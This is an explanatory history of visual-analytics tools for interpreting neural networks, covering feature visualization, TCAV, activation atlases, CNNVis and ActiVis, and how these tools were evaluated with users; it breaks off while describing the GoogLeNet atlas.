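# Interactive tools for exploring the concepts inside neural networks, and how they were evaluated

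## What these tools show and how they are tested

Interactive tools for exploring neural networks let a person browse what a trained network has learned. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose settings, often millions of numbers, are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Its accuracy is easy to measure, but finding out why it gives a particular answer is much harder because none of those numbers is labeled. The tools summarize the network's internal numbers and display the summaries as clickable pictures, maps and graphs. Researchers call this approach visual analytics, in which a person analyzes data using linked interactive displays supported by computation.

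*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the early systems and found that people built them to understand how a network reaches its decisions, to debug or improve it, to compare it with others, and to teach people how networks work. The intended users ranged from engineers who build networks to people with no technical training. Most of the work surveyed dealt with image networks, which is where the field's vocabulary comes from. Browsers for language models, which arrived in 2023, use most of the same vocabulary and add sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into more readable parts.

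### One photograph, layer by layer

An image classifier is a network that sorts photographs, such as one of a zebra, into a fixed list of classes. Many of the tools inspect a classifier called GoogLeNet, also known as Inception V1. It has 22 layers, and the usual version chooses among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

A computer stores the photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer of the network has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the photograph, and at every position it multiplies the numbers underneath by the weights and adds up the products. If the weights match a vertical boundary between dark and light, the sum is high wherever the photograph has such a boundary, such as along the zebra's stripes, and low or zero elsewhere. The sum at each position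 is called an activation. A filter's activations, arranged by position in the photograph, form a map, and the filter and its map together are called a channel.

Many papers call a channel a neuron. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes the two, using "neuron" for a single position on a channel's map.

The second layer applies the same procedure to the first layer's maps instead of the pixels, so its filters can combine edges into corners or stripes. Later layers combine these features further. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the blog post that announced the article, describes a progression in GoogLeNet from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. The final layer produces a class score for each class, and the network converts the scores into probabilities. If the network classifies the image correctly, the zebra class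 has the highest probability.

If a middle layer has 512 channels, its 512 activations at any one position on the photograph form a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Each channel is one axis of that space, and a direction between the axes corresponds to a fixed mixture of channels. Mixtures can be meaningful too. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, they obtained a black-and-white mosaic. They also found that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single channels do. Some tools display channels and others display directions, and researchers have argued for much of the field's history about which makes the better unit.

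### Synthetic images and real ones

The tools show what a channel responds to with two kinds of picture. A dataset example is a real photograph, or a patch of one, that activates the channel strongly. The program runs thousands of photographs through the network and keeps the top few, often nine. A feature visualization is a synthetic image that an optimizer builds to activate the channel strongly. The optimizer starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats.

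Without constraints, this procedure produces fine, meaningless speckle that activates the channel strongly but resembles nothing in a real photograph. One constraint penalizes large differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after these small changes remain. The strongest kind optimizes the image through a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the second network.

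Showing both kinds of picture side by side makes sense because their weaknesses differ. If all nine real photographs show a dog on a lawn, a viewer cannot tell whether the channel responds to the dog or the lawn. A synthetic image need not include grass that does not affect the channel, but it usually shows only one extreme case. Olah and colleagues studied a GoogLeNet channel whose synthetic image looks like the top of a dog's head, eyes included. When they generated several different images for it, some had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responds mainly to fur. The dataset examples supported this, and one of them was a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, and no single description fits it.

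In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a GoogLeNet channel and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs, they were also more confident and almost four seconds faster on their correct answers. This first experiment had only 10 participants, but a second with 23 repeated the result and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. The task was easy, since one of the two new photographs came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom.

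Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They asked people which of two patches of a photograph would change the activation more if it were covered. People got 68% right with synthetic images, 66 to 67% with alternatives such as dataset examples, and 60% with no pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found that the network processes synthetic images along largely different paths from natural ones, a possible reason for caution. Newer methods may do better. In a 58-person study, participants understood synthetic images made with the method in *VITAL* (2025) better than those made with earlier methods. For most of the tools in this history, though, the real photographs probably contribute more to people's understanding than the synthetic images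 do.

### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

Channels are whatever units training produced, but people often want to ask about an idea of their own, such as whether the network uses stripes to recognise zebras. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) made this possible with the concept activation vector (CAV) and a test based on it, TCAV.

The analyst collects photographs that show a concept, such as stripes (30 can be enough), and a set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer, so that each photograph becomes a point in activation space. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is an arrow of length one, perpendicular to the boundary and pointing to the striped side. Moving a photograph's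 activations along this arrow makes them more like those of striped things.

The next step is to compute whether a small move along the arrow raises the zebra score. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on photograph x, h for the function that turns those activations into the zebra score, and v for the CAV. The gradient ∇h lists, for each activation, how fast the score rises as that activation rises. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is then

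S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where the dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. The TCAV score is the share of a class's photographs for which this number is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra photographs)

In a layer with only two activations, the stripe vector might be (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (0.5, −0.2), then S = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, which is positive, so the photograph counts. If the gradient for another is (0.1, −0.3), then S = 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10, and the photograph does not count. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs count, the score is 0.8.

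That number means little by itself, because a meaningless concept can score high by chance. A classifier will draw a boundary even between two random sets of photographs, and the resulting vector may happen to point the same way as most of the gradients. For example, five random vectors might score 0.35, 0.70, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.40. Their average is 0.5, the expected value for a concept unrelated to the class, but one of them exceeds 0.8. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the stripe vector, typically 500 times, each time against a new batch of random photographs, and use a t-test to decide whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. Stripe scores that stay around 0.8 across runs would pass. In GoogLeNet, the test rejected a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras in one layer, and "striped" was the most important concept in every layer that passed.

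Even a score that passes has two limits. First, it counts only the sign of each photograph's sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 5, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision. Second, the concept is whatever the example photographs have in common, which may not be what the analyst had in mind. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first.

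TCAV was checked against a known answer. Researchers trained four networks on photographs with captions written into the image, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to find out which networks had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. For two of the networks, they also gave 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Participants correctly identified whether the caption or the picture mattered more 52% of the time, hardly better than chance.

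Collecting examples by hand is slow, so some later tools use automatic concept extraction (ACE), which cuts a class's photographs into pieces and groups the similar ones.

### Flat maps

Thousands of points with 512 coordinates each can't be plotted directly on a screen, so many tools use dimension reduction, which gives each point just two coordinates and tries to keep the structure that matters. A common choice is UMAP, from McInnes and colleagues in *UMAP* (2018). It first links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space and gives each link a weight. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) explains that the user controls how local the picture is by choosing how many neighbours to include. UMAP then places the dots by balancing attraction against repulsion, as the older method t-SNE also does, according to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025).

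Methods of this family separate existing groups well, but they can also produce groups from data that has almost none. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) contains a map with two clear clusters, made from data whose points are all nearly the same distance apart. UMAP has a reputation for preserving large-scale structure better than t-SNE, but neither method preserves distances between clusters faithfully. The review *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly read such distances as real. If a map puts a cluster of wheels beside a cluster of dog faces, researchers would have to check the original activations to learn how the network treats wheels and dogs.

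### Kinds of evaluation

A convincing display may still mislead its user or fail to help. Researchers have tested their tools in five main ways, each suited to a different question.

| Evaluation | What happens | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usage scenario | The tool's authors walk through it, often with an invented user | Can someone who knows the tool well reach an interesting finding with it? |
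| Expert case study | One or a few specialists use the tool on a real or realistic question | Does it fit a specialist's work, and what does it lack? |
| Think-aloud session | Participants work on tasks and voice their thoughts | How do people read the display, and where do they get stuck? |
| Rating questionnaire | Participants score statements such as "easy to use" | Do people like the tool and feel that it helps? |
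| Controlled comparison | People do the same task with the tool and with an alternative, and researchers score the results | Are people better at this task with the tool than without it? |

Papers often combine several kinds of evaluation. For *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) wrote three scenarios about an invented beginner, asked ten newcomers to think aloud and then give 7-point ratings, and held sessions with three doctoral students in AI. They did not compare their tool with another. Small groups are still usual. For example, twelve students took part in the study of *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for language models.

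*A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) counted evaluation practices across 71 experiments. The median experiment had 6 participants. Of the experiments, 65% collected only qualitative data, such as interviews and observations, 9% collected only measurements, and 26% collected both. Only two followed their users over a long period. The survey leaves out papers whose only evidence is a scenario written by the authors, which was the most common reason for exclusion. It also leaves out tools that let people look at a model without influencing it, a rule that excludes many of the browsers in this history. Its figures therefore describe a related field, without that field's least tested papers.

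Scenarios are weak evidence about users because the authors pick the example and know where to click, but they can still contain true findings about a network. Think-aloud sessions reveal confusion well, but users can explain a wrong interpretation as fluently as a right one, and only checking against the network can show which is right.

Ratings have a similar problem, because a high rating is useful evidence that people enjoyed a tool or found it easy, but weak evidence that they understood the network. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understood features of six vision networks. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps side by side. Some participants then clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new photograph, and others described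 the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 people. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, with a rating of 3.68 out of 5, but that network came last both on the clicking task and on how well different people's descriptions agreed. In the saliency experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

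Controlled comparisons come closest to measuring understanding, provided that the baseline is sound. Colin and colleagues reran the two-choice test that later studies had adopted from Borowski's study, but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which give almost no information about the channel. Participants should have scored 50% by chance, but they scored 60% for one network and nearly 54% for another, apparently because they could use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer. Correcting for this reversed the order of the two networks in an earlier ranking. The problem matters less when comparing synthetic with real references, because the network stays the same and only the pictures change.

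### Four levels of finding

All of this concerns the tool. What a user learned about the network, and how far they took it, is a separate question. A finding can reach four levels: someone noticed it in the tool, confirmed it by a check outside the tool, acted on it, and measured the effect of the action. The level does not depend on the kind of evaluation. A scenario can include a finding that reaches all four levels, and a careful controlled comparison may contain no finding about any network.

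In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an auction site for farm machinery maintains a network that sorts photographs into tractors, lorries and trailers. While browsing the channels that matter most for tractors, she finds one whose nine dataset examples all show muddy ground, two of them without a tractor. She suspects that the network treats mud as a sign of a tractor. She may be wrong, because a network can have a channel that responds to mud and hardly depend on it.

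She collects 200 photographs of tractors on clean tarmac and runs them through the network. It labels 122 (61%) correctly, compared with 92% of tractors in the ordinary test set. Lorries on the same tarmac score as well as usual, so the setting alone doesn't explain the drop. This result supports her suspicion with evidence from outside the tool. If the network had labelled 91% of the tractors correctly, she could have dropped the matter.

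Her action is to add a thousand photographs of clean tractors to the training set and retrain the network. To test whether this works, she takes another 200 photographs of clean tractors that neither version was trained on. The old network gets 60% right and the new one 88%, and both still reach 92% on the ordinary test set. She checks the ordinary test set as well because retraining can fix one fault and cause another.

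Real findings often go no further than being noticed. In his scenario, Michael finds 11 ImageNet photographs that are labelled "tiger cat" but that GoogLeNet classifies as "tiger", and they do look like tigers. Two of the ten newcomers spotted the same kind of mislabelling without being prompted. Huang and colleagues don't report correcting the labels or retraining the network, although anyone can more or less confirm the finding by looking at the photographs.

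Kim and colleagues got further with a network that grades photographs of the retina from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. At grade 1, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network often graded mild cases one step too high, which is consistent with this result and doesn't depend on the concept scores. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1, but the paper doesn't describe any attempt to do so.

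## 2015–2018: browsing neurons and their activations

Tzeng and Ma published a tool in 2005 that drew a neural network as a diagram, with each neuron as a node. Liu, Shi and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) that such diagrams suit small networks but become tangled for large ones. By then, ordinary image classifiers were far too big to draw this way; AlexNet, a widely used one from 2012, has 60 million weights. Designers of tools for such networks had to choose what to leave out, and the first three systems of this period left out different things.

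### The Deep Visualization Toolbox

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents an open-source program that shows a network's activations live, one layer at a time. The user points a webcam at something or loads a photograph, and the program runs each frame through a close copy of AlexNet and displays the chosen layer as a grid of small grey images, one per channel. The fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels, so the user sees 16 rows of 16 maps, each 13 by 13 positions, that change as she moves a hand or a cup in front of the camera. The grid shows all of the layer's activations but not the weights. Even the largest layer fits on one screen, and because this network has a single path from input to output, all the information behind a classification passes through every layer.

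When the user selects a channel, the program enlarges its activation map and shows nine synthetic images beside nine dataset examples. It also applies deconvolution, a method Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013, to highlight the parts of each picture that caused the response.

The synthetic images were themselves an advance. In symbols, each step of the optimization is

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

where x is the image, a the activation of the chosen unit, ∂a/∂x its gradient, η the step size, and r an operation that keeps the image recognizable. Yosinski and colleagues used four such operations. One shrinks all the pixel values slightly, one blurs the image, one blanks the faintest pixels, and one blanks the pixels that contribute least to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other.

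They also tentatively explained the speckle that appears without these operations. In the first layer, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest edges averaged 5.4. The second layer probably needs larger weights on the fine filters to make use of both, so adding fine detail becomes an easy way to raise almost any activation.

Using the tool themselves, its developers were surprised to find that many channels in conv4 and conv5 had a recognizable subject, such as text, flowers, fruit or faces. Channel 151 of conv5 responded to human faces, and also to a cat and to lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces. Channel 2 responded most strongly to dog faces, and all nine of its dataset examples showed them. When the camera image included a flowered blanket, however, the channel also responded to the flowers. This response could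 be partly predicted from the synthetic images, but not from the nine photographs. In this case, a user could learn something by changing the input that she could not learn from a fixed gallery.

The network's output probabilities jumped about when the webcam showed none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, as is common when it films a person at a desk. Often they changed in response to camera noise alone. The two layers before the output were similarly unstable, while the earlier layers were much steadier.

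All of these findings were noticed while using the tool, which puts them at the first of the four levels. Moving a face around in front of the camera was an informal test, and the face channel kept responding under changes of scale, pose and lighting, but nobody counted how often it responded to photographs with and without faces. Yosinski and colleagues suggested that new classifiers trained on top of conv4 or conv5 should favour solutions that use only a few channels, but they did not try this in the paper. Zeiler and Fergus had already gone further with static images. They reported that their deconvolution images had suggested using smaller filters, and a network with that change reached the best ImageNet results of 2013.

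The paper reports no user study. Hohman and colleagues list the toolbox among the systems that teach people how networks work, and the webcam probably helps most with teaching. A developer with a faulty network needs to know which of several thousand channels to look at, and with the toolbox she has to find them herself.

### CNNVis: grouping neurons and bundling links

CNNVis, which Liu and colleagues built at Tsinghua University, draws the whole network but shows groups of neurons instead of individual ones. In convolutional layers, it treats each channel as a neuron. It shows one representative layer from each block, and the user can expand a block to see the rest.

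To form the groups, the program runs the training images through the network and averages each neuron's activation over the images of each class. Neuron n then has a list of averages

a_n = [a_n(c₁), a_n(c₂), …, a_n(c_m)]

with one entry for each of the m classes. A clustering algorithm puts neurons with similar lists together. The user can choose k-means, which needs the number of groups in advance, or mean shift, which works the number out. With ten classes, a neuron that averages 0.9 on trucks, 0.8 on automobiles and almost nothing on the other eight would join others with the same preferences.

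This grouping assumes, as Liu and colleagues state, that neurons with similar activations have similar roles. But class averages can hide differences. Channels for wheels and windscreens might both have high average activations on trucks and automobiles and end up in one group. Users can therefore drag a neuron from one group to another, and one expert did so when he found a detector of colour patches among detectors of stripes.

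Each group appears as a large rectangle filled with image patches, one for each neuron. The patch shows the dataset example that activates the neuron most strongly, and the user can switch to the next four. More important neurons have larger patches, with importance measured by a neuron's activation or its contribution to the final result. An existing method for neatly packing patches of different sizes could take more than an hour for 25 of them, so the program splits each group into small subgroups and packs each one separately. The user can also switch the rectangle to a coloured table of the class averages, with a row for each neuron and a column for each class. The program orders the rows so that similar neurons are next to each other.

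The connections between layers were harder to draw because there can be millions of them. Liu and colleagues first drew every connection as a curve and then bundled curves that ran close together. This reduced the clutter, but it didn't group connections with similar weights, and their experts mainly wanted to see the ones with large weights.

The final method summarizes the link between two groups with two numbers, the average of the positive weights and the average of the negative ones. With a single average, weights of +0.6 and −0.6 would cancel to zero and hide the link. The program then finds the strongest link, positive or negative, and collects every link of the same sign within a fixed tolerance of it. It searches these for sets in which every group on the input side connects to every group on the output side. It bundles the links in each set, removes them, and repeats the search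 on the rest until the strongest remaining link falls below a threshold. Each bundle passes through a small rectangle between the two layers, coloured green and red in proportion to its positive and negative links. The program hides weak links unless the user asks for them.

### What the experts did with CNNVis

Six deep-learning researchers, three of whom are also authors of the paper, met the developers every two weeks for twelve months. The developers added the table of class averages because these experts could not compare neurons across classes in the first prototype. The experts also helped to choose the network and design the case studies, so the results show what people closely involved with the tool could do with it, and newcomers might do much worse.

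The base network had ten convolutional layers and sorted images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures, into ten classes. It got about 11.3% of the test images wrong. One expert, whom the paper calls E2, compared it with versions that were deeper, shallower, wider or narrower.

| Version | Test error | What E2 saw in CNNVis |
|---|---|---|
| Base network, 10 convolutional layers | 11.33% | In the top convolutional layer, each group's patches came from a single class |
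| 7 convolutional layers | 11.94% | Many more groups in the top layer mixed patches from different classes |
| 20 convolutional layers | 14.77% | Several successive layers had almost only positive weights |
| Four times as many neurons per layer | 12.33% | Several early neurons detected almost the same thing |
| A quarter as many neurons per layer | 17.39% | Some groups in the last convolutional layer mixed trucks and automobiles |

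ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, follows each layer of the 20-layer network. A layer that receives no negative numbers and has almost only positive weights produces almost only positive sums, so ReLU changes hardly anything and the layer does little more than multiply and add. Several such layers in a row can compute only what a single layer could, so E2 concluded that some of them were redundant.

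These are noticed findings with some support from error rates measured outside the tool. The error rates confirm that the altered networks were worse, but not why. E2 could have tested the reasons by removing the duplicate neurons from the wide network, or merging the nearly linear layers of the deep one, and measuring the error again, but the paper reports neither experiment. E2 said that even when he knows a network is too large for its training data, he finds it hard to decide which layer to shrink, and that CNNVis helped him locate candidates.

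The other case ended in a working repair. An expert, E3, had given the base network a different output function and a different loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Training stalled at a loss of about 2.0, when the network was still far from accurate. E3 loaded a snapshot into CNNVis and coloured the links by how much each weight was changing. The links below the top two layers were barely visible, which meant that their weights had almost stopped changing. He then coloured the links by the weights themselves and found that an overwhelming majority were negative. In the tables of class averages, whole groups of neurons had zeros for every class, and the share of such neurons grew from the early layers to the late ones.

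He could then explain the stall. Each layer multiplied the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, by mostly negative weights. Most of the resulting sums were therefore negative, and the next ReLU turned them into zeros. A neuron whose output is zero gets no update during training, so the network was stuck. E3 added batch normalization before each ReLU to rescale the sums so that they would no longer be mostly negative. The new network trained, and its error on CIFAR-10 was 9.43%.

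In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, a survey of 52 papers on visualization for machine learning, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) report that this change lowered the error by 9%, but in the original paper that figure is the error that remained. The error was 1.9 percentage points lower than the base network's, a drop of about 17%. That comparison mixes three changes, because E3's network also had a different output function and loss. Liu and colleagues give no test error for the stalled network, so the size of the improvement over it is unknown, though it must have been large. The survey's other details, six experts over twelve months with three of them authors, match the paper.

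E3's repair still reaches the fourth level of finding, because he noticed a fault, acted on it and measured the result. The successful retraining fits his diagnosis but doesn't prove it, since batch normalization generally helps training and might have fixed the network for other reasons. It was also a known technique that another engineer might have tried without looking at any visualization. E3 said he had spent a long time printing out debugging information and had given up before he used CNNVis. His account of what the tool added is believable, but it comes from one person who had helped design it.

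The published version of CNNVis analyzed only a single snapshot of a network, and all six experts wanted it to follow the network during training. Users also couldn't enter their own examples, a limitation that Kahng, Andrews and their co-authors criticized when they designed a tool for Facebook.

### ActiVis at Facebook

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) developed *ActiVis* with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook, starting in April 2016. Many kept their own test cases, such as a sentence whose correct label they knew, and wanted to follow them through the network. Others worked with data in which single examples were uninformative, such as articles described by thousands of numbers, and preferred to compare whole categories. ActiVis shows individual examples and categories in one table.

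Each column of the table is a neuron in a chosen layer. Each row is either one example (an "instance" in the paper) or a subset of examples, such as all the questions that contain the word "where". Each cell holds a circle, which is darker when the activation is stronger. For a subset, the activation is the average over its members. If two "where" questions produce activations of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) in a layer of two neurons, the row for the subset is (0.8, 0.2).

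The program computes all the subset rows at once. It stores each example's subset memberships in a table S and every neuron's activation on every example in a table A. The matrix product SᵀA sums each neuron's activations over each subset, and dividing by the subset's size gives the average activations. The computation takes about as long as testing the model, and its time grows in proportion to the number of examples, so it remains practical for very large datasets.

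Users can sort the columns by their activation on one class to see whether an example resembles that class. They can also add a row for a misclassified example and compare it with the examples the network got right.

Averages lose information here too. A neuron that is fully active on half of a subset and silent on the other half has the same average as one that is half active on every example. One Facebook researcher asked for more detail than the average, and Kahng and colleagues tried adding the spread of each neuron's values. Other researchers warned that such summaries could mislead because they miss patterns across several neurons. Kahng and colleagues then added a t-SNE map of the examples.

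An earlier version displayed every layer at once. Engineers found it overwhelming for models with close to a hundred operations, and most engineers cared about only a few layers. The final version starts with a diagram of the model's architecture, and users click the layer they want.

Much of the engineering behind ActiVis went into fitting it into FBLearner Flow, the internal web platform where Facebook's staff trained models. A developer added three function calls to a model's code, and after training the platform displayed a link to ActiVis. To save computation, the developer chose in advance which layers to record, and the screen showed a sample of about 1,000 examples, to which users could add their own test cases. ActiVis could handle text, images and tables of numbers, an advantage over tools that only worked with image networks of a standard shape.

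Kahng and colleagues recruited three employees for the case studies, under the pseudonyms Bob, Dave and Carol. Bob was a software engineer who knew language processing well and wanted to pick the best model for detecting what a user intends, for example that "I need a ride" is a request for transport. Dave, a newer engineer, prepared training data for the same kind of model. Carol was a data scientist with a doctorate in language processing. Each had one 60-minute session, which began with 20 minutes of questions about their usual work. After an introduction to the tool, they explored their own models and thought aloud.

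Carol made the most promising discovery, which was that some texts with very different content produced unexpectedly similar activations and some neurons did not activate at all. She suspected that other training settings would improve the model and decided to change them. Bob used the architecture diagram to learn how his model padded short texts. He then saw that certain words activated a layer strongly, while others he had expected to matter did not. Bob and Dave both liked being able to load their own test cases.

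Only Carol's observation came with a decision to act, and the paper doesn't report what happened when she changed the settings. It falls between the first and third levels because she decided to act without first checking her observation by any means outside the tool. Bob's observations about words are at the first level. His observation about the architecture describes the model's design, which he could have looked up in the code.

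The same paper contains two scenarios with invented users, which are easy to mistake for case studies. In the first, Susan trains a network to sort questions into six types and finds that questions beginning "What is" often end up in the class for descriptions, even when the answer is a number. The network and its 5,500 questions are real, so the pattern is a real finding, but it was only noticed. The scenario doesn't include a count of the errors on "What is" questions, which would confirm it. In the second, Alice sees that many neurons in a ranking model are silent, trains models with fewer neurons, and finds that some of them perform better. Her story would reach the fourth level if it were about a real person and included numbers, but it only illustrates how someone might use ActiVis, based on conversations with Facebook staff.

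One engineer wanted ActiVis to suggest interesting subsets, because there are endless possibilities and a user only finds what she thinks to look for. Kahng and colleagues left this for future work, along with a long-term study of whether ActiVis changed how people at Facebook trained their models. Unlike most research prototypes, the tool ran on models people were building, but deployment alone doesn't show that those models got better.

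### What the 2018 survey found missing

In a 2018 survey, Hohman and colleagues found that few of the tools for model developers had come into wide use. Two of them, Kahng and Chau, had built ActiVis. The best-known tool was TensorBoard, which Google distributes with its TensorFlow software and which mostly plots training statistics and draws the model's structure. Researchers also had no agreed definition of an interpretable network, which made it hard to judge whether any tool had succeeded.

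Scale remained a problem despite the grouping and sampling. Maps of activations become hard to use when they contain too many points, and tools that compute for a long time before drawing anything slow down model development. Hohman and colleagues argued that developers would adopt tools only if they kept up with the best current networks without slowing the work down.

They were encouraged that many teams interviewed experts before building a tool. Most teams then illustrated the result with example cases, and only some studied users. Most papers from the AI research community had no user study. They also warned that interfaces with many linked panels can overwhelm people, and recommended bringing in interface design specialists. *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, a shorter overview also from 2018, similarly concluded that researchers had not yet fully investigated how to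 bring people into the analysis.

Hohman and colleagues also complained in their survey that some methods produced striking images that viewers could not fully understand. They hoped for interfaces that combined synthetic images with attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input or network contributed to an answer.

Such a combination could explain how a network recognizes zebras in general, not only how one unit behaves. The toolbox shows responses to one image at a time, and ActiVis compares rows within a layer. CNNVis comes closest, because a user can pick out the neurons that respond to a class and follow the links between their groups. However, those links represent the weights, which are the same for every image, so they do not show which connections the network relies on when it recognizes a zebra. Summit addressed this gap in 2019. *CNN Explainer* (2020), a paper about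 a teaching tool, describes Summit as summarizing the features a network has learned and how they combine to produce its predictions.

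## 2018–2019: activation atlases, maps of what a layer responds to

In March 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined synthetic images with attribution in a series of interfaces for examining how GoogLeNet processes one photograph. It appeared in Distill, an online journal with interactive diagrams in its articles. A year later, four of the same researchers helped extend the idea to a million photographs with the activation atlas, a map of what a whole layer responds to.

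### One photograph, three techniques

For a single photograph, a layer's channel maps can together contain tens of thousands of numbers. The interfaces use feature visualization, attribution and dimension reduction to make them readable.

With feature visualization, a program can show channels as pictures instead of numbers. At a chosen position in a photograph, such as a Labrador's ear, it lists the most active channels with a synthetic image for each, which a user might recognize as a floppy ear, a dog snout or fur. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues call this a semantic dictionary. They use pictures instead of words because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear channels, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ear is and in what surrounds it. The program can also draw one image for the whole mixture of channels at a position. Doing this at every position gives a grid of small pictures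 laid out like the photograph.

Attribution estimates how much each part of the block contributed to a class score. For a channel with activation a and a class score s, the estimate is

attribution = a × ∂s/∂a

If the channel's activation is 3 and the score rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the channel contributed about 0.6. TCAV uses the same gradient but multiplies it by a concept's vector instead of the photograph's activations. In the interface, pointing at a channel shows where in the photograph it was active and which classes it supports. Clicking on it shows the channels in earlier layers that contributed most to it and the channels in later layers that it supports most.

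Dimension reduction cuts the amount of information to what a person can take in. The interface uses non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the block as the sum of a few groups, each with its own list of positions and list of channels. For example, a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels has 98,000 numbers, while six groups need only 4,176. The approximation loses some detail, and the groups fit only one photograph, so the program has to compute new groups for each new photograph.

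Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues described their interfaces as speculative and gave two reasons for doubt. Some channels respond to unrelated things, like the one for cats and cars. Attribution can also be unreliable, because the formula treats the network as linear near the current activations. This is nearly true between neighbouring layers but may not be across many layers, where their only evidence was that the results had looked consistent in their experience. The article has no user study. Its interfaces explain one photograph at a time, so to learn what the layer does in general, a user has to look at many photographs and remember them.

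### How an atlas is made

The channels of a 512-channel layer can be active in endless combinations, most of which the network may never produce. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) visualizes the combinations that real photographs cause. It compares single neurons to letters and common combinations to words, which are much more informative about a language.

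*Activation Atlas* began by running one million photographs, chosen at random from ImageNet's training set, through GoogLeNet. It kept each photograph's activations at one random position, avoiding the edges. This gave a million points for a layer, each with one coordinate per channel. A sample of 100,000 points later turned out to be enough in many cases.

UMAP then placed the points on a flat map, with similar activations close together. Andrej Karpathy had earlier arranged whole photographs in a similar way, but viewers of such a map have to guess what neighbouring photographs have in common.

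Next, the program laid a grid over the map and averaged the activations in each cell. The cell size can be chosen freely, like the width of the bars in a histogram, and in some atlases it changes as the user zooms. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook for reproducing the method, uses 100,000 activations from the layer mixed4c and a 20 by 20 grid. That gives an average of 250 activations per cell, though the number varies a lot because the points cluster. The notebook leaves cells with 10 or fewer activations blank.

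For each remaining cell, an optimizer drew a synthetic image. The usual method looks for an image whose activations h have the largest possible dot product with a target v, which here is the cell's average. An image can score well on this measure by producing very large activations that point mostly in another direction. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

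score = (h · v) × cosⁿ = (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Suppose v is (1, 0). An image with activations (5, 12) has a dot product of 5 with v, and one with activations (4, 0) has a dot product of 4. The first scores higher even though most of its activation is perpendicular to v. With n = 4, the notebook's setting, the first image scores about 0.1 and the second still scores 4. The optimizer also worked in a rescaled version of the activation space that evens out its stretched directions. This improved the pictures, though Carter and colleagues said they did not fully understand why.

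Finally, the program computed the attribution of every sampled activation to each of the 1,000 classes, averaged the attributions within each cell, and labelled the cell with the class that had the highest average. Cells that contain more activations can be drawn larger. The labels are least reliable in early layers, where an edge or a texture is weak evidence of the class without its surroundings.

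### Browsing GoogLeNet

The atlas of mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, has animal heads in the top left corner. Below them are fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on different kinds of ground, then bare ground, sand and water. The opposite side has text, people above the text, and round fruit arranged mostly by colour.

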